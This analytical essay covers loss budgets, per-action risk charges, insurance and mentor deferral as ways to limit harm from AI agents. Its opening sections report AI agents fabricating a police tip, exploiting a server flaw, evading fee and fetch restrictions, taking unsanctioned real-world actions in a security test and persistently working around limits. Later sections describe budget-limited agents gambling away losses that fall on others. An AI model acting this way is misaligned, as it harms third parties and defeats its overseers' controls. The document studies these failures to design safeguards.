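In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description.

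Submitting the false tip was free, so a spending limit would not have stopped it. The tip could have harmed detectives, the victim's family and anyone the police might have questioned, and a limit on Anthropic's own losses would not have counted harm to any of them. The harm stayed small because a filter at the receiving end caught the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found it marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

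Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists three other kinds of unintended action. Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. A spending limit would have done little to prevent any of these actions, and it could even encourage an agent to get around a fee, since that saves money.

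Other incidents were more serious. The UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the safeguards are on. But the testers had meant the attack to stay inside a simulation, so a loss budget for the exercise would probably not have included harm to outsiders.

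An owner can add other people's losses to the budget, but then has to estimate them, which takes away much of the rule's appeal.

### Small losses that add up

A limit on each action does not limit the total loss. If each action can lose at most $50,000, then 1,000 actions can lose $50 million, five times the loss that would ruin the company. A total budget prevents this only if it covers all agents and sessions together. If the company starts ten agents and gives each its own total budget of $50,000, they can lose $500,000 between them.

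An agent might also split one large action into many small ones, each of which looks harmless. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the insurance researcher Hao-Hsuan Chen proposes a charge that removes any advantage from splitting. The charge for an action is Φ(*E* + Δ*E*) − Φ(*E*), where *E* is the agent's exposure so far, Δ*E* is the exposure the action adds, and Φ is a function that rises with exposure. If exposure is the number of stores deleted and Φ is its square, the charge is 1 for the first store, 3 for the second and 5 for the third. The total of 9 is the same as the charge for one command that deletes all three.

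This works only while somebody keeps a single count of the agent's exposure. An agent can pay less if it can reset the count by opening a new session, relabelling its actions or working through another agent. Chen leaves this problem to the terms of the contract, which could group accounts under common control and count exposure over a rolling period.

Pooling makes small losses easier to bear only if they are largely independent, and agents that run on the same model may fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks normally loses 1 on average, but there is a 1% chance of a faulty model update that raises the loss to 50 on every task. The company would usually lose about 1,000, but it would have a 1% chance of losing 50,000, and spreading the work over more tasks would not help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, notes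 that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

### Harms without a price and harms nobody foresaw

To apply a loss budget set in dollars, an agent's owner must put a dollar value on every harm. Some harms, such as the exposure of people's medical records, have no agreed price. If the owner sets a budget of $50,000 and values each leaked record at $1, the budget permits a leak of 50,000 records. At $100 a record, it permits 500. If the owner leaves privacy out of the calculation, the budget doesn't limit leaks at all, because each record is in effect valued at zero.

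The owner can avoid choosing a price by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as a rule that no customer record may leave the company. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) partly takes this approach. Its agents pay nothing to read data, but the system keeps a separate budget for reading so that people can review the privacy risks. Chen leaves the pricing of privacy to future work.

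Harms that nobody foresaw are harder to limit, because nobody sets a cap on them. One example is the loss of Grigorev's website, which his agent mistook for a duplicate. A partial remedy is to sort actions by type instead of by predicted consequences. Chen uses seven classes, which include reading, adding data, irreversible deletion and commitments to third parties. The class depends on the action's technical specification, so an agent's mistaken belief about a website would not change it. If a deletion would exceed the agent's limit, the system records the proposal without carrying it out. If a commitment to a third party would exceed the limit, the system refers it to a person.

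Such a scheme might have caught the false police tip, since Chen lists form submissions among the actions that need a charge. But an agent that works through a web browser mostly clicks and types, and a click can either open a page or submit a form. The system would have to interpret each page to tell which, and it could make the same kind of mistake as the agent.

### Agents that stop when the budget runs out

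A company can enforce a budget by checking an action's largest possible loss before the agent acts, or by letting the agent act freely and stopping it once the money is gone. The second method is common (a trading account closes when its balance reaches zero, for example), but it can make an agent more reckless.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this arrangement as a survival bandit. An agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. Each payoff raises or lowers its budget, and the agent has to stop for good when the budget reaches zero. With a budget of *b* and a payoff of *R*, the agent registers only

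max(−*b*, *R*).

If an agent with 10 left causes a loss of 100, it records a loss of only 10. The person or company it works for may have to pay the other 90.

The agent maximises its total payoff over the steps that remain. The value it gives an action has two parts, the average of these shortened payoffs and the value of being able to continue afterwards. The first part favours gambling, because it hides the worst of a large loss. The second favours caution, because an agent that has stopped earns nothing more. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove which part wins under various conditions:

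| Budget | Steps left | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Any number | Takes the action with the highest expected payoff |
| Small | Many | Tends to take the action most likely to keep it going, even if it pays less |
| Small | Few | Tends to take the action with the best gains, however bad the possible loss |

The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. If the assistant asks for more detail, the user stays neutral. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant cannot lose more than 10. The average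 rises to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extremely detailed one, so the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer.

The same thing can happen in the storage problem. Suppose the agent is on its last task, has a budget of 50 left and counts no loss beyond that. Deleting then looks better to the agent than archiving if the chance that somebody needs the data is below about 57%. For the company, which bears the full loss, deleting is better only if that chance is below about 0.4%. A budget of 50 that the company checks in advance would have ruled out deletion.

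Jarne Ornia and colleagues also calculated the best strategy for a coin game. A silver coin always pays $1, while a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The golden coin pays nothing on average, yet an agent with $1 and three rounds to play should flip it first. It can then expect to finish with about $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it starts with silver. With ten rounds to play, it should start with silver.

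The researchers tested five language models of the time on the game. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when prompted to take as long as they needed, and silver when prompted to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver. This fits the theory, in which an agent must calculate well to find the advantage in gambling. But the researchers intended the test only as an illustration. Their prompt also left unclear whether a player who lost $10 would still owe the $9 it did not have, and gold is the better choice only if the debt disappears.

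A larger penalty for the bad outcome does not help, because an assistant with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. The principal can instead raise the reward for a safe alternative. In the one-round example, adding more than 8 to the reward for a neutral user makes asking for more detail the best choice. This method is sure to work only if some action shares no possible outcome with the dangerous one. Raising the reward for a satisfied user, for example, would not steer the assistant towards the moderate answer, because the extreme answer satisfies users slightly more often.

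Another remedy is to have the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by stopping. But the horizon may need to be long, and an agent with a small budget may then become too cautious to be useful.

The model assumes the principal can change the rewards but not veto actions. A company that can check actions in advance avoids the incentive to gamble, provided the check counts the whole possible loss, including the part that falls on others. The model also assumes the agent knows every probability, and so faces risk rather than unquantifiable uncertainty.

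### Charging for each action

Chen's scheme makes such a check by charging the agent for each action before it happens. The charge is the risk of loss from the action minus the risk from a safe default, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out:

charge = *ρ*(loss from the action) − *ρ*(loss from the default), where *ρ*(*L*) = (1/*γ*) log E[exp(*γL*)].

This is Hansen and Sargent's formula, applied to losses instead of payoffs and with 1/*γ* in place of *θ*. The system adds a safety margin to the formula's value and allows the action only if the total fits within the remaining budget. When it allows an action, it subtracts that total from the budget.

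In the storage problem, if 1/*γ* is 1,000 and the chance that somebody needs the data is 0.1%, the charge before any safety margin is about 3,137 for deleting and 0.02 for archiving. A total budget of 50 now lets the agent archive about 2,500 stores, compared with two when the budget counted the worst loss from each. The agent is far more useful, but only because the charge relies on a probability, which the affordable-loss rule avoided. If the estimated chance fell to one in a million, the charge for deleting would fall to about 22, and the agent could delete the data.

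Chen also proves that if each action's reserve is likely enough to cover its loss, total losses will stay within total reserves with a given probability, such as 95%. This guarantee does not limit how large the losses can be in the other 5% of cases. Deleting a store causes no loss 99.9% of the time, so in a job of up to 50 such deletions, a reserve of zero for each would satisfy the condition. Chen's formula sets a much larger reserve, but its size depends on the estimates and on *γ*, and the guarantee is not a check on either.

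Chen tested the scheme on 360 sequences of database actions that three language models had proposed, replaying each sequence with different budgets. Without any control, the average loss was about $1,075.

| Budget | Average loss | Runs in which the agent destroyed data |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

At budgets up to 5,500, the system prevented all losses by refusing every action that carried a charge. The agent could still read and add data, but it could not change or delete any. Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, let the agent destroy data in more than half the runs. An owner who did not already know the charge for deleting a table would have trouble finding the narrow range of budgets between these two outcomes.

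The results changed more gradually in a simulation of customer refunds, which also counted the cost of wrongly refusing a customer. With a budget of 400, the system released 63% of the agent's authority (a weighted share of its actions), and the average loss was $52, compared with $302 without control. With a budget of 1,000 or more, the system allowed every action, including messages to customers, and the loss was the same as without control. Chen argues that no budget can put a price on reversing an obligation to a third party, yet the system lets an agent with a large enough budget take on such an obligation.

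In a further test on a live database, the scheme prevented losses for all three models when the budget was low, but the models differed in how many more charged actions they proposed after the first refusal. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its October report to a related tendency, "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A budget has to hold against repeated attempts, including attempts that avoid the charging system. Chen acknowledges that the scheme offers no defence against an agent that gets past it.

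Insurance goes further and moves the loss to another company. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, calculate a premium for each combination of customer, task and record of what the agent did:

premium = (1 + *m*) × expected loss + *k* × CVaR₉₅.

CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and *m* and *k* set the insurer's margins. With a 0.1% chance that somebody needs the data, the expected loss from deleting is 10 and CVaR₉₅ is 200. If *m* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.1, the premium is 32.

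If the policy pays the whole loss, deleting is worth about 68 after the premium, compared with about 60 for archiving, so the insured company would delete the data. Insurance protects the company from ruin but leaves anyone else who needed the data worse off, because an uninsured company that feared ruin would have archived it. Xu and colleagues therefore separate pricing, which transfers losses, from control, which prevents them. Their system sends an action for human review or runs it in an isolated environment when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of doing so.

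On a simulated portfolio, charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average pricing error of $17,700, which the method reduced to $569. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, the controls reduced CVaR₉₅ by 72%. But no collection of settled claims against AI agents exists yet, so the researchers wrote the rules that generated the losses in these tests. Experts who checked 300 of the resulting loss labels accepted 295 unchanged, which supports the rules but doesn't show how often real disasters happen. The underlying risk score also predicted failure only modestly. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

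The method also needs agents with a fixed role and limited permissions, because otherwise their past records are not comparable. Knight's fire insurer likewise needed many similar buildings. Xu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are not insurable by themselves.

Trout and colleagues doubt that claims records will ever keep pace with changes in agents. They estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a model fitted to past claims describes agents that companies no longer use. They suggest that insurers use performance test scores as a partial substitute. This is sensible for common failures, but passing a test a thousand times is little evidence about the risk of a disaster that happens once in a million actions.

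### Whose tolerance sets the limit

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, whether the limit is a budget, a charge or an insurance policy. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an introduction to three papers, considers the claims of users, developers and society.

When losses fall only on the user, the natural guide is the user's own attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities suggests viewing the agent either as a proxy for its user or as something more like an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy should presumably take the risks its user would take, so cautious and bold users would need different loss limits. For a tool, the developer could set a standard attitude to risk and let users decide whether it suits them.

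An agent acting as a user's proxy needs reliable information about that user's attitude to risk. Developers could have the agent imitate the user's past choices, describe the user's attitude in a prompt, or train a model of the user's preferences. Rethink Priorities argues that some ways of learning these attitudes are much more reliable than others. If Dew and colleagues are right that people accept larger losses on a credit card, the limit users state may depend on how they are asked.

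Users have much less right to decide about losses to other people. A company may choose to risk $50,000 of its own money, but it cannot consent to a false murder tip on behalf of the victim's family. Developers have reason to set a stricter limit because a reckless agent can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. They also see more of the total harm. If 100,000 users each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their agent will seriously harm a stranger, most will never see it happen, but the developer should expect about 100 cases a year.

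One reasonable arrangement would let users choose the budget for their own losses but hold every agent to the same strict limit on harm to others. Developers should not set that limit alone. A developer can lose no more than its company is worth, so for very large harms it is in the same position as the survival-bandit agent. A developer close to running out of money has the most to gain from a gamble. Insurers cannot fully take over the role either. Trout and colleagues expect that the largest harms, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, will need other institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer for AI developers and government backstops. Governments that would have to pay for such a disaster have good reason to help set the limit beforehand.

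## How a cautious agent can still act

Strict limits on harm create the opposite problem, because an agent that must never risk hurting a stranger could hardly send an email. Caution always has some downside, and in the trap bandit experiment the cautious agent earned less. An agent too cautious to act does nearly no useful work, and sometimes it is no safer as a result.

### Why cautious agents stall

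An agent that judges actions by their worst expected value stops acting when its ambiguity set is too wide. In the storage problem, it archives if it can rule out a chance above 75% that somebody needs the data, so even a vague range is enough. But suppose archiving might also break a live service and lose 5,000 (in thousands of dollars, as before). If the chance that somebody needs the data is at most 5%, the agent archives only if it can put the chance of a broken service below about 1.1%. To do that with 95% confidence from records alone, it would need about 270 comparable stores that somebody had moved without breaking anything. Each further kind of disaster needs its own evidence, so the agent acts less often as it considers more of them.

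The economist Truman Bewley described another route to inaction in 1986. In his theory, people prefer one action to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the ambiguity set. Otherwise they cannot rank the two, so their preferences are incomplete. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. With a range of 0.1% to 5%, archiving is better than doing nothing under every distribution. With a range of 0.1% to 80%, archiving is no longer better at the upper end, so the agent leaves the data where it is.

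Inertia favors whatever is already happening, which may not be the safe option. Suppose somebody has scheduled a job to delete the store tonight unless the agent cancels it. With the range of 0.1% to 5%, archiving is better than deleting at 5% but not at 0.1%, so an agent with Bewley's inertia lets the deletion go ahead. An agent that compares each option's lowest expected value would cancel the job and archive the data.

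Treating inaction as safe leads to a similar mistake. A large enough leak of old customer records might ruin the company as surely as losing them would. Deleting the records then risks a loss of 10,000 if somebody needs them, while keeping them, archived or not, risks the same loss if thieves break in. A loss budget of 50 rules out deleting, archiving and doing nothing, so the agent can't use it to choose among them. The company has to compare the two dangers, however roughly, or find an option that avoids both, such as keeping an encrypted copy offline.

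### When to guard against the worst case

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin, but he recommended it only in special circumstances. According to Sunstein, they arise when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing differently. Stephen Gardiner gives the example of choosing between an option that brings either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, the second is the sensible choice, because a possible extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

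Sunstein objects that cases like this are too easy, because anyone would pay $1 to remove a catastrophic risk of unknown probability. Real precautions usually cost much more, and they may remove large benefits or create new dangers. Strict rules against genetically modified food, for example, might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

Money used to prevent one danger also can't be used to prevent another. Sunstein imagines a society that faces perhaps 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still very bad dangers, some of them 90% likely. If the society follows maximin, it will spend heavily on the catastrophes, which could leave nothing for the dangers that are 90% likely. An agent would make the same mistake if it used all its time to investigate remote disasters and didn't back up a failing disk.

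Many economists reject maximin because they think only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong under pure Knightian uncertainty, because it relies on probabilities that the chooser does not have. He accepts a version of the objection when officials know a range of probabilities. If they know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still require them to eliminate that risk. AI agents will often have similarly rough information about probabilities, which strict maximin ignores.

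Sunstein suggests comparing how bad the worst case is with what the chooser would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring a country $2 billion a year or lose it $10 million. A country following maximin would ban the technology, but if it can easily bear a $10 million loss, it has good reason to allow it. He finds maximin most defensible when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst case does not cause very large losses.

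This comparison gives a sensible answer in the storage problem without anyone having to estimate a probability. Deleting could lose the company 10,000 or gain it at most 100, while archiving could lose it 20 or gain it at most 60. Archiving is better because it avoids the much larger loss and gives up only 40 in possible gain. It is also better than doing nothing, because it risks 20 for a possible gain of 60, unless a loss of 20 would seriously hurt the company.

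The company must know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, and Sunstein concedes that this is not always possible. He also draws indirect support from experiments in which most people, asked how to distribute goods, chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum for everyone. Maximizing expected value within a loss budget has the same form. For the hardest cases, he relies on judgment rather than a rule and would accept some excess precaution. An agent whose judgment nobody trusts would have to pass those cases to a person.

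### Asking the owner

An obvious solution to the storage problem is to ask the data's current owner. Suppose finding the owner and getting an answer costs 10. If the owner says nobody needs the data, the agent deletes it, and otherwise it leaves the data alone.

| Action | Nobody needs the data | Somebody needs the data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +100 | −10,000 |
| Archive | +60 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
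| Ask an owner who is always right | +90 | −10 |
| Ask an owner who misses 1% of needed data | +90 | −110 on average |

If the owner's answer is reliable, asking beats archiving in both columns. But if the owner wrongly says nobody needs the data, the agent destroys it. When the data is needed, asking does worse on average than archiving if the owner makes this mistake more than once in 1,000 times.

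An agent that averages over both columns would tolerate many more mistakes. If there is a 5% chance that somebody needs the data, asking has a higher expected value than archiving as long as the owner misses fewer than about 5.8% of needed stores. At that error rate, the company accepts roughly a 0.3% chance of ruin for each store.

With a loss budget of 50 that allows for the owner's mistakes, the agent still could not delete the data after asking. It could use the owner's answer only to choose between archiving and doing nothing. Even if the owner were perfectly reliable, asking for that purpose would be worth its cost of 10, compared with archiving without asking, only if the chance that somebody needs the data were above 50%. Most of the value of asking in this example comes from getting permission to delete.

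A strict maximin agent will not even ask, because it could lose 10 by asking and gain nothing, but the other worst-case rules can favor asking. If the owner is reliable, the largest regret from asking is 10, compared with 40 for archiving, so a minimax-regret agent asks. An agent that compares lowest expected values asks as long as the upper limit on the chance is below 90%, so it can act across a wider range of upper limits than when archiving was its best useful option.

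Questions also take up people's time. At this price, a thousand questions cost $10 million, as much as the loss that would ruin the company, although the savings would normally cover that cost. An owner who receives too many requests may start approving them without looking, and will then not be right 999 times in 1,000. An agent therefore needs to learn from the answers and ask less over time.

### Deferring to a mentor

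In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that follows a worst-case rule and has a mentor, which can be a person or a program that people already trust. The agent has many models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the best worst-case expected reward across those models.

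The agent decides whether to defer by randomly drawing one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to its current beliefs, and calculating how well the mentor would do in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses the action if the worst-case estimate is zero, because a purely pessimistic agent would be stuck there.

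Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, the agent learns to favour the first.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers cannot describe the event. One possible model of the world matches the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until then, it predicts everything the agent sees exactly as well as the true model, so no evidence can favor the true model over it. If the agent keeps this altered model in its set, its worst-case expected reward from a plan that would immediately cause the event is zero, so it picks another plan or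 defers.

If the agent covers a share *β* of its beliefs, and the altered model has a prior probability of *a*, the probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − *β*)/*a*.

If *a* is one in a million, the agent has to cover 99.999999% of its beliefs to reach 99% safety. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make every decision for a long initial period would in effect raise the prior and make this requirement easier to meet.

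The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor are both among the agent's models. A program must also be able to recognise the event from the agent's record of what it has seen and done, so the guarantee would be of little help if a live website and a duplicate look alike in that record. The guarantee does not cover events that the mentor causes or specify how quickly the agent stops deferring. In general, nobody can compute the agent's beliefs, so engineers could only build an approximation.

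### How quickly the questions thin out

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calculates how many questions an agent needs to ask a mentor. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. The agent tries to bring that chance close to the mentor's. It never observes the probabilities, so the approach suits an agent that has no good way to estimate them.

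"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that in general, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. In the proof, situations fall into many groups, and advice about one group doesn't help with the others. The agent never asks about most of the groups, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and these risks accumulate. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 5,000 wrong guesses have a 99.3% chance of causing at least one.

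The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Advice also has to carry over between similar situations, a condition Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Under this condition, the risk added by using advice from one situation in another is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

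The agent mostly follows what it has learned, but occasionally asks its mentor what to do, at random. It also asks whenever its situation differs too much from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. As the planned number of steps grows, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

An agent may have to do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If the agent can ask a mentor for help, and similar assumptions hold, its average shortfall per step relative to the mentor falls to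 zero over time, and it asks less and less often. According to the paper, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with permanent mistakes and an unlimited number of situations.

However, the agent's questions become less frequent only slowly. If *n* is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation, the 2024 paper's limit on the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). The 2025 paper improves this to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) for avoiding catastrophe. The table uses these rates to show how often the agent asks, as a share of a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

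| Quantities describing a situation | 2024 rate | 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

These figures come from upper limits, so a real agent might ask less often. But with ten quantities, halving the 2025 share takes about four million times as many steps. An agent that reads files, emails and logs may need far more than ten quantities to describe its situation.

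Local generalisation may also fail. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to represent the two spots as very different. Grigorev's agent had no description that distinguished a live website from a duplicate. An agent that asks only in unfamiliar situations could have judged the situation familiar and deleted the site without asking.

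The guarantees keep the agent's record close to the mentor's, so they are only as good as the mentor. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to use AI at all when there is no mentor who is almost always safe. But the mentor does not have to be the best at the job. The 2025 paper describes a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent's long-run reward approaches the best possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result requires the number of situations and the number of hypotheses about the world to be finite.

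### When deferring is the best choice

An agent whose only goal is to do what its owner wants may still have no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in a game where a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) recasts this as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message about it. Here the message is a set of the human's past choices, which the robot uses to estimate how much she values each option. The robot then proposes a change from the status quo. If it defers, she either allows the change or switches the robot off, and she may misjudge options that are close in value.

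Suppose the robot estimates that the change is worth 10 more to her than the status quo, so acting at once has an expected value of 10. The table shows the expected value of deferring, calculated with their formula. The robot's uncertainty is the standard deviation of its estimate, and the noisy human's error in judging the difference between the options has a standard deviation of 40.

| Robot's uncertainty | Human makes no mistakes | Human's judgment is noisy |
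|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21.5 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| None | 10.0 | 6.0 |

A robot that is very uncertain whether a change will benefit a human gains from deferring to her, because she will usually veto a change that is bad for her. If the robot is sure of its estimate, it gains nothing from her veto, and it loses whenever she rejects a good change by mistake.

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result that deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is always optimal for an uncertain robot and ties with the best alternative for a robot that is certain. If the human does make mistakes, a robot that is certain never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if the value of her knowledge exceeds the loss from her mistakes.

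If deferring carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty does not defer, even to a flawless human. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. With an uncertainty of 40 and a flawless human, the expected gain is about 11.5, so the robot would defer at a penalty of 10 but not at 12.

In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and how precisely they calculated that uncertainty made little difference. Overconfident agents, such as the coding models that predicted far more success than they achieved, would therefore tend to ask too rarely.

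People can also appear less reliable than they are. If training forces somebody to choose between two options she cannot compare, she may choose differently each time, and the robot will interpret this as poor judgment. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to learn from people who are allowed to say neither option is better.

The robot in this game has a full probability distribution over what the human wants, so it faces risk rather than unquantifiable uncertainty. It is also uncertain only about the human's preferences. Even an owner who knows exactly what she wants cannot warn an agent about a lawsuit she does not expect.

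### Steps the agent can undo

When nobody can give a reliable answer, the agent may be able to take a reversible step first and learn something before it commits itself, as in staged investment. In the storage problem, it could make the data unavailable for three months and delete it only if nobody complained. This would reveal whether somebody needs the data for a monthly report, but not whether a lawsuit two years later will require it, and the deletion would still be irreversible.

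In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of different kinds of action in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use software tools and talk to a user. They stopped agents at 1,036 decision points and copied the state of the environment. In separate copies, they had the agent ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one, wherever that kind of action was available. They controlled only that turn, then let the agent finish the task as it normally would. The resulting 3,115 outcomes include those of actions the agent would not otherwise have taken.

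They used these outcomes to train SURE-Act, a small controller that steers another agent. For each available kind of action, it predicts the chance of success, the cost of the interaction and the chance of a critical error, which here means an irreversible action without the required authorisation. It chooses the action with the highest

*Q* = *p*(success) − *λ* × cost − *η* × *p*(critical error).

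SURE-Act is a predict-then-optimise rule, although some of its options are cautious. By default, *λ* and *η* are both 1, so avoiding a critical error is worth no more than completing one task. A company would need a far larger *η* if a single error could ruin it. The rule's choices would then depend on probabilities too small to estimate from 3,115 outcomes.

Critical errors were about equally common after every kind of first step:

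| First step | Outcomes | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 1,028 | 4.3% |
| Search | 1,008 | 4.8% |
| Make a reversible change | 861 | 3.4% |
| Make an irreversible change | 218 | 3.7% |

A likely reason is that the agent could do anything from the second turn onwards, so it could ask a sensible question and then commit an unauthorised change. The last row represents only about eight errors, and irreversible changes were available at fewer decision points, so the table does not show that irreversible changes are as safe as the other steps. It does suggest that one cautious step offers little protection unless something also restrains later steps.

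SURE-Act's gains were modest. It raised ToolSandbox's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.034 on the kinds of task used in development. On unfamiliar kinds, it raised the score by 0.022 to 0.058, depending on the model it steered. For two of the three models, the plausible range for the gain on unfamiliar tasks included zero once the researchers allowed for the limited variety of tasks. Critical errors became more frequent, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points, in every test for which the researchers give figures. Liu and colleagues therefore call this a result about competence, not safety.

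### Asking too much or too little

The same experiments show that asking indiscriminately lowers an agent's score. At fixed decision points, Liu and colleagues compared each way of choosing with the best single kind of action, picked in hindsight. Always asking scored 0.165 lower on the utility formula, and always making an irreversible change where possible scored 0.210 lower. Always searching scored only 0.007 lower. Searching uses few resources and changes nothing, so an unsure agent loses little by searching before it asks anyone.

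Rules designed to ask selectively can also ask too often. Liu and colleagues adapted the decision rules from two published systems, SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act, to the same environment. Both rules overrode the agent at every decision point, mostly to ask questions, and lengthened tasks by about half a turn. SURE-Act intervened at only 19% of decision points and scored 0.15 higher overall than the SAGE-Agent rule and 0.14 higher than the Calibrate-Then-Act rule. The adaptations used only one part of each system, so the complete systems might do better.

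SURE-Act has the opposite fault of asking too rarely. It asked in only 0.36% of decisions, and about 45% of the value it missed was at points where asking would have been best. The researchers also wrote 24 pairs of cases, each with one case where a missing fact was available in the environment and one where only the user knew it. SURE-Act ranked searching above asking in both cases of every pair, although no search could find what only the user knew.

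SURE-Act normally hands control back to the agent once it has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. When the researchers removed this limit, SURE-Act intervened at 93% of decision points, and the overall score fell 0.07 below that of the agent on its own. Near-constant supervision by an imperfect controller can make an agent less useful, even if each intervention looks reasonable.

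Teaching an agent when to ask is also hard, because the best action is often unclear even in hindsight. When Liu and colleagues repeated their trials, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A company could avoid relying on such data by requiring the agent to ask before every irreversible deletion. But the agent would then ask about every worthless duplicate, and after approving hundreds of those, an owner might well approve the deletion of a live website.

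## Whether caution learned at small stakes holds at large ones

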